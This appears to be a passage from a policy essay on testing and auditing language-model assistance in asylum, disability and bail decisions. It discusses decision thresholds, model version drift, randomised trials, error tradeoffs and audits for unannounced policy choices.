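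Suppose an agency reads the law as requiring at least a 10% risk of persecution. One applicant would face a 40% risk if her story is true and none if it is false, and the adjudicator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is true. Her claim has a 30% chance of being valid, so it succeeds if the decision threshold is 10% and fails if it is 50%. Another applicant is certainly telling the truth but faces a risk of only 4%, so his claim fails the legal test whatever the decision threshold is.

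An engineer who set the threshold at 10% because of the Supreme Court's example would be misreading the case and unintentionally treating a wrong denial as nine times as bad as a wrong grant. The agency would also have to decide whether the model should combine the two kinds of uncertainty. The first applicant's overall risk is 12% (30% of 40%), so someone who applied the legal test to that figure would call her claim valid without a second threshold.

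### Default answers in language models

An agency can use a language model without training it on any past decisions. The model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, and its developer then trains it further to give answers that people consider helpful and appropriate. So before the agency writes any instructions, the model already tends to answer questions about risk, doubt and need in certain ways. Those defaults apply wherever the instructions are vague or don't cover the question.

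An experiment with older models shows how much the defaults can differ. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, gave two OpenAI models 10,000 pairs of imaginary immigrants and asked which of each pair the United States should admit. GPT-4 almost always rejected people who had once entered without authorisation. GPT-3.5 was 34.7% less likely to choose them, and human participants in an earlier experiment were 28.7% less likely. The prompt did not tell the models how much an unauthorised entry should count. The experiment covered immigration in general, but the same default would be a serious problem in asylum cases, because how someone once crossed a border is little evidence of whether they face persecution at home.

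In homelessness services, the disagreement is about whom to help first. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues asked eight models which of two households should get scarce long-term housing. When the models were given only predictions of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one likely to do better. American services are supposed to give priority to the most vulnerable, so an agency that replaced GPT-3.5 with one of the others could reverse its policy unintentionally. Context can also change models' answers about welfare. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), many models recommended more public assistance in neutrally worded cases after the researchers had induced sadness.

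There is also evidence that models agree with each other. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) examines questions that legal texts leave unanswered and finds much more disagreement between people than between models, even when the models come from different families and the prompts are worded differently. This is encouraging for an agency that wants consistency. But if the models give the same answer to a question that the law leaves open, an agency that consults a second model won't learn from it that another answer was possible.

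Instructions can override some of a model's defaults, but they also introduce choices. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of anti-Muslim bias, includes a test prompt for summarising an asylum file in at most 100 words. The summary must be factual and neutral, and include the key elements "relevant to a credibility assessment". With so little space, a model following that instruction may well keep a mistaken date and drop a report on conditions in the applicant's country. If the prompt instead specified elements relevant to the risk of persecution, the model might keep the report and drop the date, and the summary could be just as factual and neutral.

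Past decisions can also influence a model through its prompt. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested how models choose remedies for complaints about American financial companies. Priest told the models in the prompt that about 66% of complaints end in no action, 31% in a remedy other than money, and 3% in money. Those figures came from the companies' own responses, not from findings about what customers were owed. Similarly, an asylum prompt that mentioned the current grant rate would introduce the current judges' habits, even if the model had never been given any of their decisions.

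Priest also found that the systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant changes in the facts as to writing style. Still, when two versions of a complaint differed only in style, the decision about money differed 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

### When the model changes

The clearest evidence that an update can move a model's threshold comes from academic peer review, where reviewers, like adjudicators, read a long file and apply a loosely defined standard. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave 20 models the same machine-learning conference papers and the same instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 82% of the papers. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 12%. Of the human reviews, 31% were favourable.

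The two versions mostly agreed about which papers were better. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the shares they would have accepted differed by 44 percentage points. They were rather like two of the seven judges, who rank claims in much the same order but stop granting at different points. Telling both versions to give accepting scores to roughly the top 30% did not close the gap. Opus 5.5 still gave accepting scores to 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6's share rose to 92%.

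Much of the difference was already in the written critiques. Guo removed the scores from them and asked a third model to rate each paper from the critique alone. The acceptance rate was 35 points lower with the newer version's critiques, and 24 points of that gap remained after the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative wording but keep the technical content. The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one, and in a check of 30 papers, the text supported most of the weaknesses from both. An asylum tool that only listed discrepancies could shift decisions in the same way. If an update doubled the number of genuine discrepancies it listed, officers might deny more claims.

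A new model version may be harsher or more lenient than the last. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares how model versions score essays and finds that all five version changes altered severity, in different directions even within one company's models. The agency also might not choose when a change happens. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) explains that a provider can alter how it delivers a model, or replace the model behind a name, without the customer taking part. Earlier test results then no longer describe the model in use, and the agency can't tell this from the results themselves.

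Requesting a fixed version of a model helps, but its behavior may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one model's moral judgments shifted between June and August under a fixed version. The model used extended reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in all runs later. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change.

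### Can written instructions be debated?

Supporters of these tools can reply that judges already make all these choices, mostly in private. A judge who rejects any applicant with two inconsistent dates may never have stated that rule, and colleagues may not know about it. An agency that uses a model can write a rule such as "do not treat a corrected date as evidence of lying", publish it, hear objections from refugee lawyers and change it for every case at once. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly argue that, when regulators do their job well, problems in algorithms are easier to diagnose and fix than problems in human psychology.

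This is a strong argument for writing the choices down, although judges' habits can be partly worked out from their decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, who accurately modeled British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts. But someone has to infer such rules from past decisions, and a judge who disagrees with the result can say that it leaves out what mattered. With a written instruction, everyone can at least argue about the same wording.

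People may still be unable to tell from that sentence what the model will do. Guo's instruction about the top 30% was clear, yet the two versions of Claude Opus remained 79 points apart. "Resolve reasonable doubt in the applicant's favour" is much vaguer, and how much doubt the model resolves that way will depend on defaults that nobody wrote and that may change with the next version. A public debate about the instruction is worth having, but it can't settle how the model behaves. Because the instruction applies to every claim, an official who quietly deletes it could change more outcomes than a strict judge does in a career.

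## Testing whether assistance improves consistency and accuracy

Adjudicators may ignore a model's recommendation, follow it without thinking, or follow it only when they were already unsure. The model's test scores can't show which they will do, so an agency has to compare the decisions adjudicators make with and without the model.

### A trial that would answer the question

The most direct trial extends the noise audit. An agency gives each of 400 recent files to four adjudicators, who decide independently. A computer randomly picks which two see the model's output. Each adjudicator has the model's output for some files but not others, so the strict adjudicators can't all end up on one side of the comparison. The agency then checks whether the two assisted adjudicators disagree less often than the two unassisted adjudicators on the same file. If unassisted adjudicators disagree on 25%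 of files, a trial of this size has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 17%. Detecting a smaller improvement would take more files.

A few adjudicators should never see the model, because people who use it in the morning may still be influenced by it when they decide files unassisted in the afternoon. Another group should get a cheaper remedy, such as a checklist. The agency should also plant some mistakes in the model's output, such as a summary that omits a medical report, because automation bias is hard to observe when the model rarely errs. Finally, it should compare grant rates with and without the model. If disagreement falls from 25% to 15% while the grant rate falls from 40% to 30%, the model has made decisions stricter as well as more consistent.

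No asylum or disability agency appears to have published a trial like this. The Social Security Administration's comparison of analysts who did and didn't use Insight comes closest, but the analysts chose whether to use it. Better-designed studies have been done in other kinds of courts.

### Risk scores in bail courts

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a local framework turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

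Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when they had. They required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and their decisions became no more accurate. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge released someone who then missed court or was rearrested, or required bail from someone who would have done neither. A court that evaluated the tool by how often judges agreed with it would have recorded an improvement. The trial couldn't measure whether judges agreed more with each other, because only one judge decided each case.

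Always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same facts, and following it would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did. Newer models may do better.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, much as a disability examiner does. They released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they hadn't seen the assessment and 23.6% when they had. Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues tried many assumptions about how harmful each outcome is, and the more harm they attributed to bail itself, the more often the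 assisted decisions were better. Under some assumptions, the data couldn't show whether the assisted or unassisted decisions were better.

The same formula was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. A trial in one asylum office may therefore be a poor guide to the same tool's effect in an office with stricter officers.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Much of the evidence is weak, and one earlier review rated more than half of 22 observational studies at serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, and cite a Virginia study in which the effect of the recommendations shrank over time. An agency that tests a tool for only its first month could therefore overestimate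 the tool's lasting effect.

Recommendations can have a modest effect on average but a large effect in close cases. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that recommendations make mistakes less damaging for judges, who can point to the algorithm. An immigration judge who fears dismissal for granting too many claims would have a similar reason to follow a recommendation to deny.

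Judges also differ in how well they override an algorithm's score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, mostly no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but that is only about six of the 62 judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct, while the better ones paid more attention to aggravating circumstances. An agency that banned overrides would prevent many bad decisions but lose some good ones. It could avoid that tradeoff by tracking each adjudicator's overrides, if it had a way to tell which were right.

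### A randomised trial with a language model

When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking these requests against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this work with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It gives a recommendation on whether the file satisfies each requirement and cites the relevant passages. They trained 66 law students and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group of them. Each student reviewed 12 files, with up to ten minutes per file.

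Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, averaged across requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it. The gains were largest where the answer was hard to find in a long file. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on whether sworn evidence supported the claimed balance. It rose only from 90% to 91% on whether the creditor was asking for more than the original complaint sought, although the assistant alone scored 93%. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right.

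Both groups used the same checklist, which may help on its own, so the assistant had to improve on what the checklist already achieved. However, the design may have exaggerated the assistant's benefit. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which could have made the slower, unassisted students less accurate.

The trial measured accuracy and speed but not disagreement, which we can roughly estimate from accuracy. If each reader answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, and readers make mistakes independently, two of them disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). By this estimate, assistance would reduce disagreement on the balance question from 24% to 9.5%. Disagreement would fall further if the shared recommendations caused assisted students to make the same mistakes.

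Looking for evidence of a debt is much like looking for a medical report in a disability file, so the trial is encouraging for tools that find documents. It provides much less evidence about whether AI can help with questions such as how much doubt to tolerate. Worledge and colleagues could write detailed instructions for checking each requirement, and the people who prepared their answer key agreed on 88% to 100% of answers, depending on the requirement. Asylum adjudicators have no comparable instructions for deciding whether someone is telling the truth.

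### Language models beside judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but sympathy did not. The defendant's character had somewhat swayed the human judges.

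In a second experiment, human judges and the models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, reports that the judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. Posner suggested that this strength may also be a weakness. He asked whether the audience would want law students, who also tend to apply rules rigidly, to be judges.

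Whether strict rule-following is accurate depends on the law. If a rule gives one answer, a model that applies it correctly is more accurate than a judge who misapplies it. But many laws contain standards that require judgment. American law, for instance, requires people to apply for asylum within a year of arriving, but excuses delays caused by "extraordinary circumstances". A judge who accepts depression after torture as a reason for filing three months late is applying the law. A model that almost never found circumstances extraordinary would be very consistent, but it would apply one strict judicial philosophy to every applicant.

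Experiments suggest that a prompt can determine whether an AI model decides by the law or by what is just. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rules against the fairness of the result. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Their answers varied much less than people's under either instruction, so an agency could get consistent decisions of either kind by changing one sentence in the prompt.

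Choosing a different model can also change the result. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether a party should break a contract when paying damages would cost less than performing it. On identical cases, one model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some model families recommend breach more often and others less often.

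*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. Such a comparison can show whether a model is harsher than the human decision-makers, but not which of them was right or what they would have decided after seeing the model's recommendation.

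### Repeating and rewording the question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may give different answers about the same file. Most tests of this problem use models that grade text, so they are only a rough guide to legal decisions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time at a fairly high setting for randomness, and different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two locally run models repeated their exact scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time but showed limited agreement with human raters.

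Rewording the request causes further changes in a model's answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 model graders on 880 items and compared how much their answers varied when the prompt was reworded with how much they varied when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 when models had to place something on an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the others. If the same is true of asylum files, a tool that rates credibility from one to five will be less stable than one that answers a yes-or-no question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording on questions of legal interpretation but still matched human judgments poorly.

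Human judges are inconsistent too. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, most judges made the same decision in 60% to 80% of pairs of similar cases. This isn't directly comparable with a model's 86%, because the models received identical text, while the judges' cases were only similar and some of the differences may have justified different decisions.

An agency can test a tool's stability on its own files before any adjudicator sees it. It could submit 100 files ten times each, then reword the instructions, reorder the evidence and improve the applicant's legal argument without changing the facts. Wills tested whether the order of evidence affected GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in simplified criminal cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had 20 models decide legal cases after reading arguments from two advocates of varying ability. The effect of advocacy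 matters in asylum, where many applicants have no lawyer. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a model that denied every claim would pass all these tests.

### The missing answer key

To measure accuracy, an agency needs to know which decisions were right. In bail cases, the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe, a difficulty called the selective labels problem. Researchers can see whether someone the judge released returns to court, but not whether someone the judge jailed would have returned.

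Nobody can observe whether people in jail would have offended if released, but randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 arrested people into two equal groups, and judges see risk scores for only one of them. In each group, they release 750 people and jail 250. In the group without scores, 150 of the released people commit a new crime, compared with 130 in the group with scores. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The judges with scores must therefore have jailed about 20 more of these people and about 20 fewer who would not have offended. Counting both wrongful releases and unnecessary jailings, the scores reduced mistakes by about 40 per thousand people.

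This method doesn't work for asylum. People who receive asylum stay, so nobody finds out what would have happened to them at home. Some refused applicants do go back, but hardly anyone follows up on them. Even a complete record of what happened to them wouldn't show which refusals were wrong, because eligibility depends on risk. If 100 refused applicants each faced a 10% chance of imprisonment for their politics, about 90 would avoid imprisonment, yet all 100 might have been entitled to asylum.

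Disability agencies can see whether refused claimants later earn money, but that doesn't show whether the refusal was correct. One claimant may return to work in great pain because the rent is due, and another may be able to work but unable to find a job. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes for the right answer, and each has its own bias.

| Substitute | Decisions it covers | Main source of bias |
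|---|---|---|
| Reversal on appeal | Mostly refusals that someone challenged | People without lawyers rarely appeal, and deferential reviewers let many doubtful decisions stand |
| Expert panel | Any the agency chooses | Experts answer open policy questions in their own way |
| Later re-examination | Claims that come back | People who return differ from those who give up, and their circumstances may have changed |

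Reversals are easy to count but can be misleading. If a tool makes denials better written but no more correct, fewer will be reversed, and the tool will appear to have improved accuracy.

A parole study shows both the value and the limits of re-examining decisions later. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) trained a model to predict rearrest using data on 4,168 men whom New York's parole board had released. They then tested it on 6,784 men who had been refused parole and left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately but slightly underestimated violent ones. They estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the arrest rate.

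But the refused men were older when they got out, and the board may lawfully consider things other than risk, such as the seriousness of the original crime. Similarly, if a disability claimant loses in 2024 and wins in 2026, the first decision may have been wrong, or the claimant's health may have worsened.

An expert panel is probably the best option for a trial, because the agency can give it a random sample of grants and denials. The panel shouldn't know which decisions came from assisted readers or see the model's output. For each file, it should say whether the law requires a grant, requires a denial or permits either. The agency can then count errors only where the panel finds that the law requires one result. Where the law permits either, the agency should report any change in the grant rate separately, as a change in policy. Panel members will sometimes disagree about a file's category,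 and the agency should publish those splits, since a majority vote would hide them.

### Weighing bias against spread

An agency might accept a model that is slightly wrong on average if it removes a lot of disagreement. A formula from statistics shows when that trade is worthwhile. Suppose adjudicators estimate how much a claimant can still work, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their mean squared error, the average of their squared mistakes, has two parts:

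mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average estimate is from the truth. Variance measures the estimates' spread and is the square of their standard deviation.

| | Bias | Spread | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Model with a small bias | 10 | 5 | 125 |
| Model with a large bias | 25 | 5 | 650 |

A model with a spread of 5 beats these judges if its bias is below about 19 points. Some of the judges' spread is hard to defend. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which a ten-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7% less likely to rule for the applicant.

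Removing this kind of variation can help even if the model learns from judges' own decisions. In research on New York bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a model trained only to predict what judges would do would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The model presumably inherited much of their bias but dropped some of their noise.

If judges average their own estimates with those of the heavily biased model, their bias becomes 12.5 and their spread about 10, both between the values for unassisted judges and for the model alone. Their mean squared error is about 263, better than the unassisted judges' 400 or the model's 650. This assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated to the model's and that the judges give both estimates equal weight.

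An agency needs to know the right answers to measure bias, but not to measure spread. If it measures only spread, both models in the table look equally good, because both have a spread of 5. The agency then can't tell whether it has cut the judges' error by more than two-thirds or increased it by more than half.

The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A model that overestimates everyone's ability to work by 10 points gets the same score as one that underestimates it by 10, although the first denies benefits to people who qualify and the second grants them to people who don't. Suppose claimants qualify if their capacity is below 50, and the estimates follow a bell curve. The judges will wrongly refuse a claimant whose true capacity is 45 about 40% of the time. The model that overestimates by 10 will do so about 84% of the time, even though its mean squared error is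 less than a third of theirs. If the claimant's true capacity is 55, the judges will wrongly allow the claim about 40% of the time and the model almost never will. An agency that chose this model for its lower error would wrongly deny more claimants near the line and wrongly allow fewer.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Mean squared error measures each decision separately, but a claimant who loses can usually try again. Suppose a disability claim can go to two examiners and then a judge, each of whom would wrongly refuse a valid claim 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Then 0.8% of valid claimants would lose at all three stages. Now suppose all three follow recommendations from the same model, which are wrong for 10% of valid claims. Each decision is half as likely to be wrong, but 10% of valid claimants now lose at every stage, more than twelve times as many.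 Real adjudicators' mistakes aren't fully independent, since they read many of the same documents, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

An error in a shared model also affects similar claimants everywhere. If one judge misunderstands how police in a certain country treat gay men, some applicants lose, but others get a better-informed judge. The same error in a model reaches every office at once and removes the disagreement between adjudicators that might have alerted someone to the problem.

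Using a second model for appeals may not be enough to provide an independent check. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Although the models come from different companies, they all ranked three ways of producing the reasoning in the same order on every criterion. Their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). However, the human graders barely agreed with one another on at least one criterion, so the models had no firm standard to match.

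In the same study, the quality of a model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. An appeal officer who checks whether a recommendation is well argued may therefore miss a wrong one.

The trial can detect shared mistakes if the agency counts the files on which both readers disagree with the expert panel. Suppose unassisted readers are each wrong on 15% of files, and both are wrong on 4%. Assisted readers are each wrong on 10%, but both are wrong on 8%. Disagreement between readers falls from 22% to 4% and individual accuracy improves, but the share of files that a second reader would fail to correct doubles. An agency with results like these could still use the model for first decisions if the people who hear appeals read the file without seeing the model's output.

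## Auditing a model for policy choices nobody announced

A trial can show that a tool has lowered the grant rate without showing on which open policy question it applied a stricter answer. Adjudicators using the tool may not notice the stricter answer either. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that legal analysis from a language model seems neutral and objective, so decision-makers could easily overlook its value judgments. Auditors look for those judgments directly, mainly by testing the model on files where adjudicators disagree.

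A Polish study comes close to such an audit. Polish disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care because they can't meet their "basic life needs" alone, and assessors have to interpret that phrase. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two professions rated people's functioning similarly, but physicians found a need for care in an average of 3.67 out of ten cases and psychologists in 5.35. In interviews, most physicians took basic needs to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships.

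The models found a need for care in an average of 3.57 cases, and most of them defined the phrase as the physicians did. An agency that tested them only against physicians' grant rates would have thought them excellent, without learning that it was adopting one profession's reading of the law. The samples are small, and the average comes from repeated runs of only seven models, so the resemblance to physicians needs confirming.

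### Step 1: List the open questions

The auditor should write this list before seeing any of the model's output. Someone who has seen a model deny most claims that lack supporting documents can easily conclude that the law required documents all along. For each question, the list should give the competing answers, the legal authority for each, and the facts that raise the question. One question might be whether a corrected date counts against an applicant. Some adjudicators treat a correction as a sign of fabrication, while others treat it as a normal lapse of memory. The question arises whenever the interview and the written statement give different dates.

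Priest took a similar precaution when auditing decisions about financial complaints. Before the main test, Priest sorted the features of a complaint into delivery (such as grammar and politeness), structure (such as chronology) and content (such as evidence and harm), and decided which should affect the remedy. Priest also preregistered the main hypotheses and tested them once, on complaints not used in the earlier work.

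An asylum auditor could sort facts into those the law requires adjudicators to consider, those it forbids them to consider, and those whose weight it leaves open. The forbidden facts belong in a bias test. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests language models as judges, suggests some that are easy to forget, such as the defence lawyer's gender and the judge's age.

### Step 2: Find files that divide adjudicators

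A noise audit supplies these files, provided its readers haven't seen the model's answers. Two readers per file are enough to estimate how often adjudicators disagree, but more are needed to tell which outcome most adjudicators would favour on a particular file. Even five may be too few. If 30% of all adjudicators would grant a claim, five readers will split 3–2 one way or the other about 44% of the time, and most of them will favour a grant about one time in six.

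Language models can help choose files for people to read. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models' accuracy fell as they disagreed more, so their disagreement helped identify the difficult items. An auditor still needs a random sample, because models often agree with each other on questions that divide people. Simulated readers are also a poor substitute for human readers. When the researchers prompted models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' own writing and dissertations, the answers varied relatively little.

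### Step 3: See which way the model decides

Suppose five adjudicators read 200 asylum files. At least four of them agree on 140 files. They split 3–2 on the other 60, with a majority for granting in 30 and for denying in 30. The model decides the same files and matches the majority on 137 of the 140 clearer ones. It grants only 12 of the 60 close files, all among the 30 where the majority would grant.

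On the close files, the model agrees with the majority in 12 of the 30 that lean towards a grant and in all 30 that lean towards denial. Those 42 agreements, plus the 137 on the other files, bring its total to 179 out of 200, or 89.5%. But all 18 of its disagreements on the close files are denials. Two other models could score the same 89.5% while deciding the close files very differently.

| Model | Grants among the 30 leaning towards a grant | Grants among the 30 leaning towards denial | Total grants on close files | Agreement with the majority on all 200 |
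|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 0 | 12 | 179 (89.5%) |
| Balanced | 21 | 9 | 30 | 179 (89.5%) |
| Lenient | 30 | 18 | 48 | 179 (89.5%) |

Accuracy alone would give an agency no reason to prefer any of these models, although the lenient one grants four times as many close claims as the strict one. Accuracy counts a mismatch in either direction the same, and the 140 clearer files make up most of the total. Even a model that denied all 60 close claims would score 83.5%.

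The auditor should therefore report both that the strict model agrees with the majority on 97.9% of the clearer files and that it grants 20% of the close ones, where 50% of the adjudicators' votes were for a grant. Luck can't explain the difference, since a model that tossed a coin for each close file would grant 12 or fewer less than twice in a million tries. Because there are only 60 close files, the true grant rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.

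The readers' written findings can show which questions account for the denials. Suppose the 60 files break down like this:

| Question that divided the readers | Files | Majority would grant | Model grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to trust an account without documents | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| Whether late disclosure counts against the applicant | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| What counts as a particular social group | 20 | 10 | 9 |

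This model seems much stricter than the adjudicators about doubt, but not about who belongs to a particular social group. The groups compared are small, so these results are leads to follow up.

A test of legal or arithmetic skill wouldn't have uncovered any of this. In the contract study by Rizner and Krzus, every model correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract would pay, about $2,001, but they gave very different advice about whether to break it.

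*Generative Gap Filling* argues, more hopefully, that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers and judges can choose when to be sceptical. That would help if the model were unsure about the same files as the adjudicators, which an auditor can check in its scores on the 60 close files. A score near 50% would warn the adjudicator that the claim could go either way, whereas a score of 5% would hide the disagreement.

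### Step 4: Change one fact at a time

An auditor can test how a single fact affects a model's decisions by changing only that fact in a copy of a file. Comparing different applicants' files can't establish what caused a denial, because they differ in many ways at once. Suppose the auditor takes 100 files in which the applicant described a sexual assault at the first interview, and alters a copy of each so that the applicant first mentions it eight months later. If the model grants 46 of the originals and 31 of the altered copies, late disclosure lowered the grant rate by 15 percentage points.

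Late disclosure cuts the odds of a grant roughly in half, from 46:54 to 31:69. Odds make it easier to compare the effects of different facts. If adding a medical report nearly doubles the odds of a grant, it roughly offsets late disclosure in the model. The agency can then ask whether it wants a medical report to have that effect.

The auditor could also measure how much weight adjudicators give the same fact by dividing the copies among them so that nobody sees both versions of a file. If they grant 44 of the originals and 38 of the altered copies, late disclosure lowers their grant rate by 6 points, compared with 15 for the model.

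Past decisions can provide a rougher comparison. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes software for California parole hearings that could turn 30,000 transcripts into a spreadsheet with fifty facts about each hearing. Researchers can then use statistical models to find the facts that seem to influence the outcome. The resulting weights are less trustworthy than those from an experiment, because people who disclose late may differ from others in ways the spreadsheet doesn't record.

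For a disability tool, the auditor might keep the content of the evidence the same and change its source. In one copy of the case file, the claimant reports being unable to sit for more than twenty minutes. In others, a daughter, a physiotherapist or a treating doctor records the same limit. If the model allows far more claims when the doctor records it, the auditor has measured how much less weight the model gives to the claimant's own report.

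One-fact tests can miss combinations. Late disclosure might matter only when there is no medical report, so an auditor interested in three facts, each present or absent, would need all eight versions of a file. With more facts than that, it is easier to vary them at random and estimate the weights statistically. Mao and Zhao did this with nine characteristics of imaginary immigrants. They gave each applicant a score *V*, the sum of the weights for that applicant's characteristics, and assumed that a model choosing between applicants A and B picks A with probability:

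P(A) = e^*V*ₐ ÷ (e^*V*ₐ + e^*V*ᵦ)

With weights fitted to 10,000 choices, the estimated probability that GPT-4 would admit someone rose by 15.6% if they were fleeing persecution rather than joining family, and by 97.5% if they had a contract with an American employer rather than plans to look for work. The same method would work on a current asylum tool.

The auditor needs controls to interpret these results. Submitting identical copies shows how often the model gives different answers to the same file. Changing a fact that should matter, such as removing the only threat from the file, shows whether the test can detect an effect. Priest did this by adding a documented bank error to some complaints.

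Someone should also check the altered files for accidental changes. Priest told two models to rewrite complaints without changing any facts, and two other models then checked a sample of the rewrites. One checker flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the sample, and the other did so in 11.7%.

### Step 5: Repeat the tests in other words, languages and versions

The auditor should start with the exact instructions in the live tool and then vary them, because only some policy choices change with the wording. Katz and Zamir found that models became somewhat less rigid about legal rules when the prompt asked them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges in their experiment, and none worked.

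Language needs its own test because many asylum applicants speak through interpreters. A Spanish speaker who says "me detuvieron" may mean that the police arrested her or only that they stopped her, so two competent translators may choose different words. The auditor can submit both translations and the original to the model. If the model grants the claim under only one translation, the outcome depends on the translator.

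One possible remedy is to have a model rewrite every statement in the same plain style before anyone assesses it. When Priest tried this, GPT-4o-mini's gaps between writing styles associated with more and less education shrank by 94%. But the rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it didn't make decisions on individual complaints more stable, so it needs the same audit as the model itself.

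All these results may no longer hold when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* followed investment decisions by models from five providers over 13 months, using founders who differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, providers had retired two by the following September and withdrawn a third from the service the study used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as large as before. Every model showed that preference in every round, so an agency using an old audit could still identify the right bias but misjudge its size.

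Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but missed the promised period in both cases the study could check. The study recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, rather than once a year. Guo likewise advises checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each new version.

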